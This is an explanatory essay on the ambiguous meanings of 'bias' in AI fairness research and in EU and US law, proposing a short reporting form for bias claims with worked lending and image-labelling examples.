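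*Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) cites a review by Nanayakkara and colleagues of the broader impact statements that accompanied papers at major AI conferences. The statements often mentioned bias, but it wasn't always clear whether the word referred to a social problem or a technical one. If researchers leave this unclear when describing their work's effects on society, they are unlikely to be more careful elsewhere.

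### Separate bias from unfairness

Lindloff and Siegert think much of the confusion comes from treating "unbiased" and "fair" as the same thing. They imagine a model that designs a school curriculum using data from every child in the world. The data represent every group correctly, and the curriculum treats all children alike. These include a physically disabled boy in Africa and a girl in Europe with selective mutism, which stops her from speaking in some situations. It may still be unfair to expect both to learn the same things at the same speed.

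Lindloff and Siegert conclude that the problem in this case is discrimination, not bias. They propose three categories:

- "Technical bias" is the constant that a neural network adds to its weighted inputs, which shifts the point at which it changes its answer.
- "Bad" social bias, or discrimination, is unfair treatment based on characteristics that are irrelevant to the outcome, such as race in hiring.
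- "Good" social bias, or equity, takes account of relevant differences, such as a pupil's needs.

Their definition of discrimination doesn't fit their own example. The curriculum makes no distinctions between children, relevant or irrelevant, and its fault is that it ignores relevant ones. "Technical bias" also has two meanings in their paper. Before they define it as the constant in a neural network, they use it for systematic errors caused by flawed data or algorithms. (Friedman and Nissenbaum's "technical bias" is different again.)

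The larger difficulty is that people often disagree about which characteristics are relevant, and calling one side's view "good bias" doesn't settle the argument. For example, a lender may argue that income is relevant because it helps predict repayment, and a critic may reply that women earn less because employers underpay them.

Edenberg and Wood also want to separate the meanings of bias, but they object to Danks and London's neutral use of the word. When members of the public demand an end to algorithmic bias, they usually mean prejudice and injustice. If "bias" means any deviation from a standard, no system can be free of it, and opponents of change could dismiss the demand as a request for "round squares".

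Suppose a regulator complains that a lender's model is biased against women, and the lender replies that all models are biased. The reply is true in the neutral sense of "bias" but irrelevant to the complaint, and it works only because the complaint is vague. It would not answer the charge that the lender refuses 30% of women who would repay and 10% of such men. A specific claim therefore guards against the evasion that Edenberg and Wood fear, whichever definition of "bias" people prefer. Edenberg and Wood agree that it helps to identify the kind of bias, the people affected and the stage at which it arises.

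They also consider replacing talk of bias with talk of justice and equity. They warn that this could lead to the same disputes in new words, because people who all want equality may disagree about what should be equal. A company could then use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. In response, they draw on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that people with different theories of justice still agree that clear cases, such as racial discrimination, are unjust.

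That is a reasonable way to decide which disparities most need action. It would help less in comparing studies, since one paper that reports an "injustice" might measure loan approvals and another might measure insulting image captions.

### Describe a model's position instead

In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) would keep "bias" for systems that make decisions but replace the term for general uses of language models. A law or a benchmark can supply the standard for a loan decision, but there is no obvious standard from which a chatbot's poem or its view of a political dispute could deviate.

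Murray-Rust and colleagues' alternative, "positionality", comes from feminist work on knowledge. It means the standpoint from which someone speaks, which that person can state, take responsibility for and defend against challenges. They argue that it makes sense to ask what standpoint a language model's text reflects, because users treat the text as if someone had said it and often trust it more than they should. They don't think that language models are people or have lived experience.

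An example from research by Miceli and colleagues concerns websites that require users to give their real names. Asking whether the software is biased against certain names can hide more basic questions, such as what makes a name real, who decides, and whether the site needs the rule at all. There is no universal standard for a real name, so anyone who builds such a system has to decide what counts as one.

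Murray-Rust and colleagues trace a language model's position through several layers, including the text used to train it, later adjustments to its behavior, a company's standing instructions to it, and the conversation itself. At each layer, they separate the standpoint of the people involved, what those people intended, and what the system does. For example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, tried to filter out harmful material, but their filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people.

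This is a useful way to find problems that a test of error rates would miss. But Murray-Rust and colleagues go too far in arguing that general use provides no "counterfactual output" to compare with the real one. A tester can ask a chatbot for two reference letters, changing only the applicant's name. Even the C4 example is easy to describe as a prediction disparity, because a researcher could measure the share of documents in each dialect that the filter removed.

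Positionality also can't be measured on a scale, so descriptions of two chatbots' standpoints may show how they differ, but not which one treats women worse or by how much. That comparison isn't needed for poetry, where a distinctive voice is often the point, but for reference letters it is the one that matters most to the people concerned.

### Keep the word loose

Sociologists use "boundary object" for something that several groups can share even though each understands it differently. A map of a forest, for instance, can help hikers and loggers discuss the same place. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that "bias" can be a boundary object in discussions of harm, citing *Bias as Boundary Object* (2023), by Grill, Fischer and Cech.

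Probably the best defense of using "bias" loosely is that it lets a statistician, a lawyer and a tenants' group discuss a lender's model before they agree on what is wrong with it. A more precise term, such as "disparities in false negative rates", would draw fewer people into the discussion.

A shared word helps different groups most when each group also has its own more precise definition. Fairness researchers often lack one, even when they work on the same task. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* calls for the research community to develop "a more cohesive understanding" of bias that includes its social and ethical sides as well as its technical ones.

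Researchers can use "gender bias" in a title, where the familiar phrase helps people find the paper, and state in the abstract which gap they measured, so that others can check the claim.

### Has the law settled the meaning?

Lawmakers could give researchers a common definition of bias, but Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated* that the European Union's AI Act regulates bias without defining it. He instead uses a 2021 definition from the European Commission, which describes bias as systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes.

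The Act's main rules on bias apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring. Article 10 requires developers to examine training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. In Article 10, bias is something in the data that may cause discrimination.

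Article 15, by contrast, refers to "biased outputs". That provision applies only to systems that keep learning after their release and aims to stop their outputs from distorting the data they learn from next. The Act therefore uses the same word for the source of a problem and for its effects, as fairness researchers do.

The focus on data suits the case of the lender whose clerks recorded women's late payments as defaults. It works less well if the records are accurate and the bias comes from a design choice, such as the lender's cutoff. Meding thinks the Act tends to overlook such sources of bias. However, the Act requires technical documentation to cover potentially discriminatory impacts, and the EU's older discrimination laws may still apply to a system's outputs.

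Those older laws distinguish two kinds of discrimination without depending on the word "bias". Direct discrimination is treating someone less favorably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination is applying a seemingly neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, which can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. A prediction disparity might be evidence of either kind, but it wouldn't be enough to prove a violation.

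In 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards organizations to write technical standards meant to fill in the details of the AI Act. Meding warns that the standards have to stay within the law, so they may not be able to require tests of outputs where the Act requires only tests of data. The standards are also late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

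The amendment makes it easier to measure some disparities. A lender can't compare approval rates by ethnicity without knowing or estimating its applicants' ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends the exception to organizations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. According to the amendment's preamble, users' actions can also cause bias.

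According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the exception allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough, and requires them to delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

The amendment's preamble refers to "the adverse effects of biases, including discrimination", which again treats bias as a cause of discrimination. Researchers who define algorithmic bias by output would call the unequal treatment itself the bias. Legal practice is unlikely to settle this difference soon. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the amendment delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for uses such as credit scoring and by 12 months for AI in certain regulated products.

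Outcomes matter more in American discrimination law. Edenberg and Wood cite the US Supreme Court's ruling that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". This idea, known as disparate impact, resembles a prediction disparity, except that an employer can defend a practice by showing that it relates to job performance.

Even a widely accepted legal measure could mislead researchers. Edenberg and Wood cite Arvind Narayanan's argument that disparate impact became the usual definition of unintentional algorithmic discrimination partly because it is easy to measure. Measuring it requires only an existing dataset from one setting at one time. Such a dataset would not show how being refused a loan affects a family's chances ten years later.

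### A short reporting form

Researchers can also use the four elements of a complete claim about bias as a reporting form. The form would be more useful if it included the metric, how the researchers assigned people to groups, and the evidence for any claim about the bias's origin.

| Element | What to report |
|---|---|
| Standard | What the result should have been, and why |
| Manifestation | What the model does, with the metric and a figure for each group |
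| Affected group | Who is affected, and how the researchers decided who belongs to the group |
| Origin | The claimed cause and the evidence for it, or "not tested" |

If teams could write "not tested" for the cause of a gap in error rates, they could report the gap without implying a cause, and readers would not have to guess what "algorithmic" means.

Reporting each group's results separately matters because a summary figure can hide which groups are worse off. Li and colleagues note that studies of more than two groups often report the standard deviation of the groups' results. A model that is 90% accurate for three groups and 70% accurate for a fourth would have a standard deviation of 8.7 points. So would a model that is 70% accurate for three groups and 90% accurate for the fourth, even though it has the lower accuracy for three groups instead of one.

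Li and colleagues give a sentence from the abstract of *Men Also Like Shopping* as an example of ambiguity. It reports that "datasets for these tasks contain significant gender bias" and that "models trained on these datasets further amplify existing bias". Li and colleagues think the unclear meaning of "gender bias" weakens these findings. Filling in the form for this sentence separates it into two claims that use different standards.

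| | Claim about the dataset | Claim about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Equal numbers of women and men doing each activity | The gender ratio in the training photos |
| Manifestation | Women are 66% of the people cooking | Women are 84% of the people cooking in the model's predictions |
| Affected group | Women and men, as labeled in the photos' annotations | Women and men, as labeled by the model |
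| Origin | Requires evidence about how people chose the photos | Uneven training data and a rule of picking the likeliest label are plausible causes |

A complete entry would also explain who labeled the people in the photos, whether the labelers went by appearance alone, and the reason for each standard. If women did 66% of the cooking in the places where people took the photos, the dataset would represent those places accurately. An equal split would then need a moral justification, for example that a model shouldn't learn to treat cooking as women's work.

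Once the form is filled in, the ambiguous sentence could become: "Women are 66% of the people shown cooking in the training photos, but 84% of the people the model predicts are cooking in similar photos. Across 212 activities, the more common gender's share rises by an average of 5 percentage points."

This version is only about 15 words longer and doesn't need the word "bias". But the original abstract also gives figures for cooking, so it is clearer than Li and colleagues' criticism suggests.

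Using Li and colleagues' terms would not have fixed the sentence. They classify the paper as about Type II Bias, but under their definition a dataset can't have Type II Bias. Readers also couldn't tell from the term that the model exaggerated the pattern in its training data. If the model had labeled exactly 66% of the cooks as women, it would not have amplified the pattern for cooking, but it would still have linked cooking with women.

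### What the form cannot fix

Even a precisely described gap may be due to chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticizes the common practice of calculating one number and comparing it with a fixed threshold. In small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, chance alone can push the number over the threshold.

Suppose a lender approves 16 of 20 women who would repay (80%) and 810 of 900 men who would repay (90%). The gap is 10 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 18 points, so the lender's underlying approval rate could be much lower for women than for men, or even somewhat higher. With 2,000 women and the same rates, the margin would be less than 3 points. Li and colleagues define any gap above zero as bias, so almost every test on a limited sample would appear to find some.

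Ferrara proposes using different statistical tests for large and small groups, and identifying groups that are too small to support a conclusion. Researchers could easily add a margin of error to the form, but they would still need more data to find out whether the lender with 20 women treats women differently.

Researchers can also fill in the form honestly and still mislead people by choosing a convenient metric. Meding calls this "fairness hacking". The lender in the opening example was 80% accurate for both women and men. It could name equal accuracy as its standard, report both figures, and leave out that it wrongly refused women three times as often as men. Choosing the metric before seeing the results and reporting every metric the team tried would both help.

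Equal results also don't guarantee that a model treats groups the same way. Ferrara describes a model that favors a group based on one feature and penalizes it based on another, so the two effects cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A second program then predicts each person's group from those values. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the original model treats the groups differently.

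That test applies a demanding standard of its own. A lender that used only income and applied the same rule to everyone would fail it if men earned more on average. Income would tend to raise men's scores more than women's, and the second program could use that difference to guess who is a man. Whether the lender should fail depends on whether income is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, which no statistical test can decide.

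The form also can't make different measurements compatible, though it would help a reviewer see a mismatch sooner. And a team could complete every row without speaking to anyone the system affects, although Blodgett and colleagues regard speaking to those people as an essential part of the work.

Finally, the form assumes that the system is worth having. Edenberg and Wood note that Helen Nissenbaum, who helped write the influential 1996 definition of bias in computer systems, has since called attempts to "solve" bias a "seductive diversion". They can distract people from asking whether anyone should build or use a system. People could reasonably object to the police using a face-recognition program at protests even if it were equally accurate for every group.
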